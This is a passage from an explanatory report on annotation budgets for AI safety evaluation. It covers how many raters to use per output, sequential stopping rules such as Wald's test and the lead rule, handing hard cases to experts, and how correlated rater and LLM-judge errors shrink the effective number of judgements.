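| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
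| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 possible answers | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 possible answers | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Korn and Welty conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few. This holds when the metric is total variation, but when the metric is accuracy, one or two judgements per item did best on four of the five datasets.

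Collecting more judgements per comment can make a comparison by accuracy less reliable, because a majority vote hides small differences between models. For example, on a comment that 70% of raters call toxic, model A answers "toxic" 70% of the time and model B, with 30% noise, about 64% of the time. That gap shows up in the score with one answer per comment, but with 101 answers both models have a majority for "toxic" more than 99% of the time, and the gap disappears. With a budget of 2,500 judgements modelled on the toxic comments, the better model came out ahead in 86% of comparisons at K = 1 but in only 56% at K = 25.

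The large values of K for total variation leave very few items. On DICES, 500 judgements at 80 per conversation cover six conversations, and the best designs for the other datasets cover between one and eight items. This can be enough in the simulation because model B is equally noisy on every item. Real models tend to fail on particular kinds of request, and a handful of conversations could easily include no requests of those kinds. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other kinds of noise. They also lacked the budget to test their recommendations on newly collected judgements.

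The best K also depends on the statistical method. For total variation on DICES, K = 80 gave the lowest p-value, but K = 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval, the range of plausible values for the difference between the models. So a team that reports intervals would choose a different K from a team that reports p-values.

### How large the difference between the models is

Homan and colleagues asked a similar question about numerical ratings, using simulations fitted to seven datasets, most of them about offensive or hateful language. Five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures, including mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the raters' average score. With 1,000 items, reliable detection by this measure took at least 25 raters per item. At 20 cents each, those 25,000 judgements would cost $5,000.

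No such figure holds in general, because small differences between models are much harder to detect than large ones. On the toxic comments, detecting the smallest simulated difference with mean absolute error took at least 10,000 judgements. Doubling the difference reduced this to 2,000, and doubling it again reduced it to 500. On a set of tweets about Brexit, even 100,000 judgements were not enough to detect the smallest difference. A developer who compares two successive versions of one chatbot may well face a small difference, in which case rules of thumb derived from large differences are unreliable.

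*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached the opposite conclusion about K using real ratings. It collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from professional translators, drew many smaller studies from those ratings, and counted how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference found by the first. For the same total number of ratings, one rating per document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

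The two lines of research are compatible. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average scores, and averages benefit most from new items. They also used trained professional raters, which may have reduced the noise that extra ratings would average out. They tested only one and two ratings per item, so their result does not rule out gains from ten or more on tasks where opinion is divided.

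Riley and colleagues found a larger effect from how they assigned the work. Rankings for English to German were about twice as stable when the same translator rated every system's version of a document as when they assigned the versions without that constraint. A harsh translator then lowers every system's score, which does not change the ranking.

### Following the same rater across outputs

In practice, a strict rater is strict on hundreds of outputs in a row, but Pandita and colleagues and Homan and colleagues both treat the judgements on one item as unrelated to those on the next. The simulations so far therefore understate how much a rater's strictness matters.

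Suppose five people each judge the same 200 outputs, and people's personal rates of answering "harmful" vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average rate then varies between groups of five with a standard deviation of 5/√5, or 2.2 points. Having the same five people judge 2,000 outputs would not reduce this variation. If the 1,000 judgements came from 1,000 different people instead, the standard deviation from this cause would be under 0.2 points.

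Pandita, Korn, Welty and Homan (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the effect by resampling real judgements instead of simulating them. DICES suits this because every rater judged every conversation. In one version, the researchers kept each sampled rater's answers across all the sampled conversations. In the other, they drew raters afresh for each conversation, as if nobody had judged more than one. They then added noise to one of two artificial models, as in the earlier work, and tested whether they could tell from the data which model was better.

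At 5,000 judgements, the p-value for accuracy was 0.045 when the analysis tracked raters and 0.019 when it did not, both below the 0.05 threshold. When the difference between the models was smaller, 25,000 judgements were enough for a significant difference in accuracy without tracking, but no number up to 50,000 was enough with it. A project that ignores who gave each judgement can therefore report a difference that a new group of raters would not confirm.

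Rating in batches also increases the number of judgements needed. In the toxic-comment data, the same small group of people judged all 20 comments in a batch, a common arrangement in crowdsourcing. When the researchers resampled whole batches, the smallest sufficient budget for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 judgements. The budget also rose fivefold for three other measures and doubled for three more. With smaller batches and more varied groups of raters, each person's habits would affect fewer comments.

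The study also gives reason not to rely much on a single "best K". For accuracy on DICES, it found a best K of 40, whereas *Forest vs Tree* found 1. Tracking raters cannot explain the difference, since the version without tracking also gave 40. The results probably differ because one study simulated answers from a fitted distribution and the other reused real ones. This suggests that the best K is sensitive to modelling choices that no project can check beforehand. The researchers also acknowledge a weakness in resampling. If only five people judged a comment, drawing a hundred judgements from those five repeats their opinions and cannot show what a sixth person would have thought.

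### Telling two models apart

All of these evaluation studies concern how many judgements it takes to detect that one model is better than another. One judgement per output can be enough, even though a single judgement is often wrong. If raters are right 80% of the time, 1,000 outputs with one judgement each will have about 200 wrong labels. The comparison can still be accurate because the errors affect both models and largely average out. That averaging doesn't help a user who receives one of the mislabelled replies.

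The number of judgements needed for an individual label depends on how often raters are right on outputs of that kind. If they are right 80% of the time and err independently, five judgements keep the error rate below 6% and nine bring it to about 2%. On the hard outputs, nine judgements still leave 38% of the labels wrong, and comparing two models does not reveal which outputs those are.

A safety claim about one system depends on its rate of harmful outputs, and rater errors that cancel in a comparison do not cancel in a rate. Suppose system A produces harmful outputs 2% of the time and system B 4% of the time, and the raters miss half of all harmful outputs but raise no false alarms. The measured rates are then 1% and 2%. The raters have ranked the systems correctly, and with enough outputs the difference will be highly significant. But if the release limit is 3%, system B passes when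 it should fail. Having the same raters judge both systems made the translation rankings much more stable, but it does not correct this error. Riley and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover the absolute quality of a single system.

A significant difference between two systems is not evidence about harms that neither produced in the test. Six conversations were enough to distinguish two simulated models on DICES, but a sample that small will almost never contain a rare harm, whether six or eighty people judge each conversation.

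## Rules that ask another rater only when needed

A project that plans five judgements per output can stop once three raters agree and still record the label that the full panel would have given. With independent raters who are right 80% of the time, this lowers the average from 5 judgements to 3.6 and leaves accuracy at 94.2%.

Stopping while further judgements could still change the outcome saves more of them. If the project stops as soon as one answer leads by two, the same raters reach almost the same accuracy, 94.1%, with 2.9 judgements on average. Under this rule, though, the label can differ from the panel's, and its accuracy depends on assumptions about how raters err.

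### Wald's test and the lead rule

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the method behind such rules, the sequential probability ratio test. After every judgement, the project compares how well two explanations fit the answers so far:

ratio = P(these judgements, if the output is harmful) / P(these judgements, if it is harmless)

Suppose every rater is right with the same known probability *p*, on harmful and harmless outputs alike. A "harmful" judgement then has probability *p* if the output is harmful and 1 − *p* if it is harmless, so it multiplies the ratio by *p*/(1 − *p*). A "safe" judgement divides the ratio by the same number. After *h* "harmful" and *s* "safe" judgements,

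ratio = (p / (1 − p))ʰ⁻ˢ

The exponent is the lead of "harmful" over "safe". Neither the order of the judgements nor their total number affects the ratio.

The project chooses how often it will tolerate a false alarm on a harmless output (α) and a missed harm on a harmful one (β). It stops with the label "harmful" when the judgements so far are at least (1 − β)/α times as probable for a harmful output as for a harmless one, and with "safe" when that ratio falls to β/(1 − α) or below. Because every record that ends in "harmful" meets the upper limit, a harmful output is at least (1 − β)/α times as likely as a harmless one to get that label, which keeps the false alarm rate to about α. The same argument in reverse keeps the rate of missed harms to about β.

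If raters are right 80% of the time and the tolerance for each type of error is 0.5%, the upper limit is 0.995/0.005 = 199. Each judgement multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by 4. The test therefore stops when one label leads by four judgements, because a lead of three gives a ratio of only 64, while a lead of four gives 256.

At that lead, correct labels are 256 times as frequent as wrong ones, so the error rate is 1/257, or 0.4%. Each judgement moves the lead towards the right answer by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. When collection ends, the right answer is four ahead, or very rarely four behind, so its average final lead is 3.97. Dividing 3.97 by 0.6 gives an average of 6.6 judgements.

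| Stop at a lead of | Wrong labels | Average judgements | Fixed majority with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | about 10 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | about 15 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3 | 21 |

The chatbot's reply about the ceiling light illustrates the rule. The first three raters judged it "safe", "harmful" and "harmful". Suppose that both labels were equally likely beforehand, and that five more raters answer "harmful", "safe", "harmful", "harmful" and "harmful".

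| Judgement | Answer | Lead | Odds that the reply is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | 1 for "safe" | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | harmful | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 3 | harmful | 1 for "harmful" | 4 to 1 |
| 4 | harmful | 2 | 16 to 1 |
| 5 | safe | 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 6 | harmful | 2 | 16 to 1 |
| 7 | harmful | 3 | 64 to 1 |
| 8 | harmful | 4 | 256 to 1 |

The project stops after eight judgements, split six to two, which is seven fewer than a fixed panel of fifteen would need. For the other outputs, it stops after four unanimous judgements about 41% of the time and needs sixteen or more 3% of the time. A project that uses this rule therefore has to budget for the average number of judgements and accept that a few outputs will need many more.

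Under the same assumptions, no other rule with the same error probabilities needs fewer judgements on average than this test, whether the output is harmful or harmless. In *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing*, Li, Chen and colleagues cite the 1948 proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz.

The simple lead rule fails when raters are better at judging one kind of output than the other. If a rater has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99, a "harmful" answer multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.01, or 70, and a "safe" answer multiplies it by 0.3/0.99, or about 0.3. It therefore takes four "safe" judgements to outweigh one "harmful" judgement. Wald's test still works, but the project must track the ratio itself, because the lead no longer determines it.

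A less obvious weakness is that the rule treats a record of 104 to 100 the same as one of 4 to 0. Both have a lead of four, so both give odds of 256 to 1. But a nearly even split among 204 raters is strong evidence that raters are not right 80% of the time on this output. Wald's calculation cannot account for this because it takes the 80% as given.

### When nobody knows how hard an output is

The lead rule leaves more wrong labels than expected when the assumed rater accuracy is too high. In the mixed collection from the fixed-number comparison, raters were right 80% of the time on 900 easy outputs and 55% of the time on 100 hard ones. Stopping at a lead of four takes about 7,500 judgements and leaves about 34 wrong labels, while collecting nine judgements on every output takes 9,000 and leaves 55. But 31 of the 34 errors fall on the hard outputs, where a project that trusted the 0.4% error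 rate would expect fewer than one.

Researchers then at Microsoft designed a rule for outputs of unknown difficulty. They measure difficulty by the gap between the probabilities of the two most common answers, here called the margin. The margin is 0.6 if 80% of raters would give one answer and 20% the other, and 0.1 if the split is 55 to 45.

The original rule, from *Adaptive Crowdsourcing Algorithms for the Bandit Survey Problem* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013), is to stop after *t* judgements if the lead exceeds C√t, where the project chooses C. The threshold uses a square root because the lead that chance alone typically produces grows at that rate. If raters are equally likely to choose either label, a lead of about ten is ordinary after 100 judgements. A lead of ten after only ten judgements is strong evidence that raters favour that label.

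Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, added a term that lowers the required lead as judgements accumulate:

stop when lead ≥ C√t − εt

The label is then the more frequent answer. A larger C reduces errors but requires more judgements. ε is the margin between answers below which the project accepts a higher error rate, because telling such close answers apart would take too many judgements.

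The proof that the rule works splits the lead into drift and noise. If the margin is *g*, the lead of the more common answer grows by *g* per judgement on average. Subtracting *g* × *t* from the lead after *t* judgements leaves a random walk with no average drift, which usually stays within a few multiples of √t of zero. Abraham and colleagues let C grow slowly, as √log(t²/δ), where δ sets the tolerated error. The chance that the walk is further than C√t from zero at judgement *t* is then at most of order δ/t². Since the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite, the chance that this ever happens is at most of order δ.

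The rule gives a wrong label only if the less common answer leads by C√t − εt, even though the drift favours its rival. When the margin is at least ε, this requires such an excursion, with the noise moving more than C√t in the wrong direction. The rule therefore gives the more common answer with probability at least 1 − O(δ), where O(δ) means a fixed multiple of δ.

The number of judgements needed follows from the same picture. The lead grows in proportion to *t*, while chance variation and the required lead grow in proportion to √t, so the lead eventually exceeds the required one. Without ε, this takes a number of judgements of order 1/margin², apart from a slowly growing logarithm, so an output with a margin of 0.1 needs about 36 times as many as one with a margin of 0.6. Abraham and colleagues also showed in 2013 that no rule with a guaranteed error rate can improve on this order. With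 ε, the number is of order 1/(margin + ε)², and for ε = 0.2 the output with the smaller margin needs only about seven times as many judgements as the other. In exchange, the project gives up its guarantee for margins below 0.2.

### What the rule does with C = 2 and ε = 0.2

These values make the rule easy to follow on paper.

| Judgements so far | Required lead | Closest record that stops |
|---|---|---|
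| 3 | 2.9 | 3 to 0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 5 to 1 |
| 9 | 4.2 | 7 to 2 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 15 to 10 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 34 to 30 |
| 80 | 1.9 | 41 to 39 |
| 91 | 0.9 | 46 to 45 |

Three unanimous judgements are enough. The required lead then rises to five at judgement 25 and falls again. It reaches zero at judgement 100, where even a tie would satisfy the formula. In fact collection ends by judgement 91, because an odd number of votes always gives one answer a lead of at least one. (The published rule rounds the required lead up or down at random, which changes these details slightly.)

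A label based on 46 votes to 45 is very weak evidence of what most of the rater pool thinks. If every level of support in the pool was equally likely beforehand, the votes make it only about 54% probable that most of the pool agrees with the label. The project has paid for 91 judgements and learned that the output divides people, which is useful, but the label doesn't show that.

Rating stops after the first three judgements for a quarter of evenly split outputs, and only about 8% are still open after 52. The project can at least tell from a long record that an output was difficult, but a label produced by chance after three judgements looks the same as a label on one of the easiest outputs.

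Abraham and colleagues proved in 2013 why no adjustment of C and ε can fix this. If a rule that treats both answers alike has a worst-case error rate of ρ, it stops on an exact tie with probability at most 2ρ. When the answers are nearly tied, any label the rule produces is wrong about half the time, so a rule that often stops on ties must often be wrong on near-ties. Such a rule has a worst-case error rate of one half if it always produces a label, which is another reason to allow the verdict "not settled".

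Reingold and Narodytska (2016), in *Adaptive Condorcet-Based Stopping Rules Can Be Efficient*, add a "too close to call" answer for cases in which two alternatives nearly tie. They report that this greatly reduces expected stopping time, since the project no longer has to find a winner in those cases. The simplest version is to cap the number of judgements and record "not settled" if the rule has not produced a label by then. With the rule above and a cap of 25 judgements, a project will record "not settled" for about 28% of evenly split outputs and 25% of hard ones, but only about 0.2% of easy ones. The other 72% of evenly split outputs will still get a label by luck.

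The following error rates compare this rule with a lead of four and with a fixed panel of nine, again for independent raters.

| Raters who are right | Nine judgements | Lead of four | C = 2, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0% wrong | 0.4% wrong, 6.6 judgements | 0.9% wrong, 6.2 judgements |
| 60% | 27% wrong | 17% wrong, 13 judgements | 15% wrong, 15 judgements |
| 55% | 38% wrong | 31% wrong, 15 judgements | 30% wrong, 18 judgements |

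Both sequential rules use more judgements on harder outputs, where they use more than the panel does, and both are more accurate than the panel in every row. Neither makes the labels on hard outputs reliable. When 60% of raters are right, the margin is exactly 0.2, where the guarantee should begin, yet 15% of labels are wrong. The guarantee requires C to grow, and a fixed C of 2 is too small. With C = 4 the rule is much stricter, since it cannot stop before twelve unanimous judgements and still needs a lead of 20 at judgement 100. A project that sets C and ε should therefore simulate the error rate at several levels of difficulty before it starts, instead of relying on the theorem.

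### Evidence from Microsoft's platform

Abraham and colleagues tested whether difficulty varies so much by analysing logs from UHRS, Microsoft's in-house crowdsourcing platform. They selected tasks with at least 50 questions and questions with at least 50 answers, which gave 20 tasks, 2,700 questions, 3,000 workers and 250,000 answers. The margins were spread almost evenly over a wide range, so a rule designed for one level of difficulty would suit only a small part of the work.

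The number of answers makes this strong evidence about that platform, but it may apply less well to safety projects. The questions had so many answers because Microsoft used them to train or check its workers, and such questions may differ from ordinary ones. Many of the platform's tasks were for a search engine, and the paper omits their details for commercial reasons.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 questions with margins spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.6, meaning raters were right between 55% and 80% of the time. Their rule had a lower error rate than a majority vote among a fixed number of raters, for the same average number of judgements per question. Values of ε between 0.2 and 0.3 did best.

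They also replayed real judgements from the RTE data, in which Snow and colleagues had asked ten workers whether one sentence follows from another. The rule needed about 6 judgements per item on average to match the error rate from using all ten, about 11%. At 20 cents per judgement, labelling the 800 items would cost about $960 instead of $1,600. The rule could not reduce the error rate, because stopping early cannot add information that the ten workers did not supply.

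On a third dataset, 500 web pages rated for adult content by about 100 people each, the rule again did better than a majority vote of a fixed number of raters. Abraham and colleagues did not have the official answers, so they scored the rule against the majority of all the ratings. The result therefore shows only that the rule predicts what a large crowd would say, which may not be the right rating.

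All these comparisons test the rule against fixed panels or other methods that collect a fixed number of judgements. They are good evidence that stopping early saves money, but not that the square-root formula beats simply stopping when one label leads by three or four judgements, which is easier to explain to raters and auditors.

### Giving better raters more weight

Abraham and colleagues also divided the workers in the UHRS data into nine groups by error rate and the questions into nine groups by difficulty. The worst workers' error rate was only 4 percentage points higher than the best workers' on the easiest questions, but 50 points higher on the hardest. A project therefore loses little by asking any rater about an obvious output, but its choice of rater matters a great deal when the output is difficult.

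Nobody knows beforehand which outputs are difficult, so Abraham and colleagues use the number of judgements already collected as a sign. All raters start with a weight of 1. In one version, the weight of a good rater grows by 10% with every judgement the output has received, and that of a bad rater shrinks by 10%. By the tenth judgement a good rater counts 2.4 and a bad one 0.4. The lead becomes a difference between sums of weights, and the required lead changes to match:

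stop when weighted lead ≥ C√(w₁² + … + wₜ²) − ε(w₁ + … + wₜ)

In simulations based on the UHRS error rates, weights that changed did better than constant weights, which did better than no weights. Changes of any size between 5% and 20% worked about equally well. Even the unweighted rule beat a fixed panel with weights, so varying the number of judgements helped more than using weights.

To weight raters, a project must know which ones are reliable. Abraham and colleagues suggest scoring workers by how often they agree with the final labels. They simulated a system with 1,000 workers that sends questions to those with the best scores, while still trying workers with little track record. It reduced the cost of a label by 35% to 50% compared with choosing workers at random. They also warn of "self-fulfilling loops". If highly rated workers share a mistake, their wrong answer becomes the final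 label, agreement with it raises their scores, and the system relies on them even more.

This risk arises because Abraham and colleagues define the correct answer as the most probable one, which suits a search company that wants to know what its users think. But by that standard, the wrong painkiller dose, with a margin of 0.8, is one of the easiest outputs in the collection, and the rule with C = 2 will usually label it "safe" after three judgements.

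### Rules that use known error rates

*CrowdScreen* (Parameswaran, Garcia-Molina and colleagues, 2012) requires more information. It assumes that the project knows the prevalence and its raters' two error rates, and that all raters are equally accurate and err independently. With these assumptions, the project can calculate a good stopping rule before collecting any judgements.

They draw the rule on a grid, with the number of "no" answers along one axis and the number of "yes" answers along the other. Each point is marked with an instruction to ask again, pass the item or fail it. From the error rates, they calculate step by step the probability that an item of either kind reaches each point, which gives the average number of questions the rule needs and how often it errs. They then look for the grid that needs the fewest questions on average while respecting a limit on errors and a cap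 on questions per item. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best grid if the rule may choose between instructions at random, with set probabilities, at some points.

In the paper's small example, recast as a safety problem, half of the outputs are harmful, raters flag 20% of harmless outputs and miss 10% of harmful ones, and each output gets two judgements. If both raters answer "harmful", that label is wrong 5% of the time. If they disagree, "safe" is the better guess, but 36% of these outputs are harmful. The overall error rate is 11.5%, because raters disagree on only a quarter of outputs.

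This rule would meet a 12% limit on overall error, although more than a third of its split decisions are missed harms. Parameswaran and colleagues describe an alternative that applies the limit at every stopping point. It requires more questions, but they recommend it when errors are disastrous, as in screening for disease. A project that will act on individual labels has good reason to choose it, because the overall error rate includes many easy outputs that were never in doubt.

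Waiting for each answer before requesting the next could take days for an output that needs sixteen judgements. Parameswaran and colleagues point out that a project can instead send out a batch of requests, process the answers one at a time and cancel the remaining requests when it reaches a stopping point on the grid.

Li and colleagues drop the assumption that raters are equally accurate and give each rater an individual sensitivity and specificity. Their adaptive test, Ada-SPRT, extends Wald's by also choosing whom to ask next. Each judgement adds a penalty equal to a fixed fraction of the penalty for a wrong label. The goal is to minimise the expected total penalty, with a cap on the number of judgements.

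The solution works backwards from the cap. When no judgements are left, the best label is the more probable one. With one judgement left, the project calculates, for each possible ratio and each rater, how much that rater's answer would reduce the chance of an error, and whether the reduction is worth the price. It repeats the calculation for two judgements left, then three, until it has a complete plan. The two limits at which the project stops asking move closer together as the cap approaches and meet there, because waiting is worthwhile only if more judgements can follow.

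The best rater to ask next depends on the answers so far. Suppose rater A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, rater B has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95, and one judgement remains. If an output has a 20% chance of being harmful given the answers so far, asking A doesn't help. A flags so many harmless outputs that "safe" is the better label whatever A answers, so the chance of an error stays at 20%. Asking B lowers it to 12%. If the output has an 80% chance of being harmful, asking B doesn't help, and asking A lowers the chance of an error to 12%.

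In practice nobody knows every rater's accuracy, so Li and colleagues estimate it, along with the prevalence of harm, from the judgements as they arrive. The basic version treats missed harm and false alarms as equally bad, though Li and colleagues (2017) describe in a preprint how to weight them differently. With equal weights, the optimal policy can be absurd for safety work when harm is rare. If the proportion of harmful outputs is lower than the price of one judgement relative to the penalty for one error, the optimal policy is to label every output "safe" without asking anyone.

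### Caps and handing over to experts

Liao, Kar and Fidler (2021), in *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets*, combine early stopping with a cap of three human answers per image. A computer vision model first guesses each photograph's class. Human answers then update that guess, and the system estimates each worker's accuracy along the way. After every round, it computes the risk of each label, meaning the expected loss from the label being wrong. Images with a risk below 0.1 are finished, and the others go back to the workers unless they have reached the cap.

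The researchers noticed that accuracy stopped improving while a few confusing images kept using up answers. They advise ending collection when the set of finished images has not grown for several rounds, then handling the remaining images separately, possibly with experts.

Suppose a safety project has no first guess from a model, both labels are equally likely beforehand, and raters are right 80% of the time. The first two raters agree on 68% of outputs, which brings the risk of a wrong label down to 5.9%, below the limit of 10%. If they disagree, a third judgement gives one label a lead of one and a risk of 20%, so under a cap of three judgements the output goes to an expert. The third judgement can never settle the label under that cap, and the project might as well skip it. Allowing a fourth judgement reduces the share of outputs that go to experts from 32% to 10%.

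On hard outputs, where raters are right only 55% of the time, a cap of three sends half to the expert. The first two raters settle the other half, and 40% of those outputs get the wrong label and never reach the expert.

The reported savings are large. In a simulation with about 125,000 images, the system reached 87% accuracy with just under one human answer per image, and many images needed none because the model's guess was good enough. A smaller trial with real workers reached 91% accuracy on 1,878 images with 3,088 answers, half as many as an earlier method required. That accuracy may be fine for training an image classifier, but it is far too low for finding a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

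Liao and colleagues also found that simulations gave results that were too optimistic when the simulated workers made mistakes at random. Real people confuse particular classes with each other, so their errors cluster. When the researchers based the simulated workers on real confusions, the same method needed considerably more answers. This warning applies to every simulation of stopping rules, including the calculated tables above.

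### How Space Warps retires an image

Some of the largest uses of sequential rules are in citizen science, in which members of the public help with research. In one such project, Space Warps, volunteers search for gravitational lenses, galaxies whose mass bends the light of objects behind them into arcs or multiple images. Lenses are rare and automated searches turn up many false candidates, so finding them resembles finding rare harmful outputs.

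*Space Warps* (Marshall, Verma and colleagues, 2015) divided a survey of the sky into some 430,000 overlapping images. About 37,000 volunteers made 11 million classifications in eight months, an average of at most about 26 per image. After each batch of answers, the system updated the probability that an image contains a lens and stopped showing images with a low probability, which astronomers call retiring an image. The search reduced the collection to 3,381 candidates.

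*Space Warps II* (2015) reports that images in the same search could leave the first stage either by being rejected or by passing the detection threshold. Volunteers then took a second, more careful look at only the images that passed. Marshall and colleagues expected the final sample to contain over 90% of the lenses, and they expected about 30% of its candidates to be real. Such a sample suits astronomers, who can check a few thousand candidates but not 430,000 images.

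The method requires knowing how accurate each volunteer is, and the project measured this directly. It mixed images with simulated lenses and images known to contain no lenses into the stream, told volunteers immediately whether they had been right, and used the results to decide how much each person's answers should count. A safety project could do the same by inserting outputs whose correct labels it already knows, which would avoid the circularity of scoring raters by their agreement with one another.

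The measured accuracy applies only to cases like the inserted ones. Marshall and colleagues left out simulated lenses that would be hard to spot, because they wanted volunteers to learn from the simulations, and they caution that the search may miss real lenses of that kind. If a safety project tests its raters with obvious insults and recipes for explosives, it will overestimate how well they detect a subtly dangerous medical reply.

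A later search gives a rough check on real objects. *Survey of Gravitationally-lensed Objects in HSC Imaging (SuGOHI). VI* (2020) sent experts the 1,577 images with a lens probability above 0.5, a cut-off the paper calls arbitrary. Volunteers had correctly identified 49 of 52 known lenses, and the three they missed were all hard ones. This result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%. The project had also used those lenses for training, so the miss rate on unfamiliar ones may be higher.

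Retiring items that look unpromising saves effort, but missed cases remain among them. Experts examined only the candidates that volunteers had promoted, so they could remove false alarms but could not recover a lens that volunteers had rejected. A safety project with the same design should have experts judge a random sample of the outputs it retired as "safe". Otherwise, it will have no direct measure of missed harm on its own data.

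### What each rule takes for granted

All of these rules count each judgement as independent evidence. If raters share a blind spot, the wrong label builds a lead just as quickly as the right one would, and the rule stops early with unjustified confidence. Judgements in Space Warps were not independent even by design, since volunteers could read other people's opinions of an image before classifying it.

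| Rule | Independent errors | What "correct" means | Accuracy of raters | Cost of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a lead of *m* | Assumed | The true label | Known and equal, on harmful and harmless outputs alike | Equal |
| C√t − εt (Abraham and colleagues) | Assumed | The most probable answer | Unknown, with rough grades as an option | Equal |
| CrowdScreen (Parameswaran and colleagues) | Assumed | The true label | Known and equal among raters, but may differ by kind of output | Equal |
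| Ada-SPRT (Li and colleagues) | Assumed | The true label | Known or estimated for each rater | Equal, with weights as an option |
| Risk limit with a cap (Liao and colleagues) | Assumed | The true class | Estimated for each rater during the work | Set in the formula for risk |
| Space Warps (Marshall and colleagues) | Only approximate | Whether the image contains a lens | Measured on images with known answers | Set through the thresholds |

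## When raters make the same mistakes

A *shared error* is a mistake that several raters make on the same output for the same reason. The *effective number of judgements* accounts for such errors by giving the number of independent judgements that would carry as much information as the correlated ones a project has collected.

### What ten judgements are worth

Score each judgement 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The Greek letter ρ (rho) stands for the correlation between two raters' scores across many outputs. If each rater is wrong with probability *q*,

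ρ = (P(both wrong) − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Two raters who are each wrong 20% of the time and err independently (ρ = 0) are both wrong on 4% of outputs. If ρ is 0.2, they are both wrong on 7.2%, and when one makes a mistake, the other makes it too 36% of the time.

Averaging *k* independent scores divides their variance by *k*. Correlation makes the variance of that average larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so the project has in effect collected fewer judgements:

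effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Ten raters with ρ = 0.2 count as 10/2.8, or about 3.6, independent raters. As *k* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so no number of raters with this correlation can count as more than 5.

| Raters | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 10.3 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 20 | 5 | 2.5 |

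At 20 cents a judgement and ρ = 0.2, going from ten raters to twenty raises the cost of a label from $2 to $4 and adds 0.6 effective judgements.

### A blind spot behind an average

Suppose each rater has a 0.9 probability of catching each of 90% of harmful outputs, and a 0.2 probability of catching each of the other 10%, perhaps because seeing the harm takes medical knowledge. Average sensitivity is 83% and ρ is 0.31. Raters in a second group always catch the same 60% of harmful outputs and catch each of the rest with probability 0.57. Their average sensitivity and ρ are almost the same as the first group's, so the formula gives both groups the same effective number, even though their majority votes behave very differently.

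| Raters in the majority vote | Harm found, with the blind spot | Harm found, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 89% | 84% |
| 9 | 90% | 87% |
| 101 | 90% | 97% |

Panels without the blind spot keep improving, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, but panels with it stop improving at about 90%, as in the earlier example where one output in ten misled most raters. The effective number measures how much the average judgement varies by chance, so it doesn't show whether most raters are wrong about a particular kind of output.

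A lead rule doesn't reveal these mistakes either. A project that stops at a lead of four will label 99.6% of the blind-spot outputs "safe" after an average of 6.6 judgements, the same average as for outputs that raters get right 80% of the time. If the project assumes 80% accuracy, it will expect to miss about 4 of 1,000 harmful outputs but will miss about 100.

Real raters can do this badly on some items. *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks* (2019) estimated how reliable five people were on each item of RTE, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Two of them were right on all of the fifteen items where their estimated reliability was highest, but on only 40% and 60% of the fifteen where it was lowest. A third fell from 87% to 7%. These figures cover each person's own worst items, so they don't show how much those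 items overlap between people.

### Nine AI models that count as two

The most detailed measurement of shared errors comes from AI models, not people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6.

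All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. All nine gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. If the models had made errors independently at the same individual rates, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

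Standard methods of weighting votes by accuracy closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets. Using models from different companies didn't help much either, since the three most correlated pairs were all cross-company.

Some of these "errors" are disputable, because fewer than half of the hundred people chose the official answer on 22 of the 51 items. But disputed items can't explain the whole result, because the same models counted as 1.99 votes when they chose the better of two chatbot replies, a task with fixed correct answers.

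Adding more models barely raises the number of effective votes. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of language task and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. When the aim is to match the spread of human answers instead of the single correct one, the same 32 models do as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people.

### Measurements on people

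Comparable figures for people are scarce. According to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, most major papers on training AI models with human feedback don't report rater agreement in their methods sections, let alone correlated errors.

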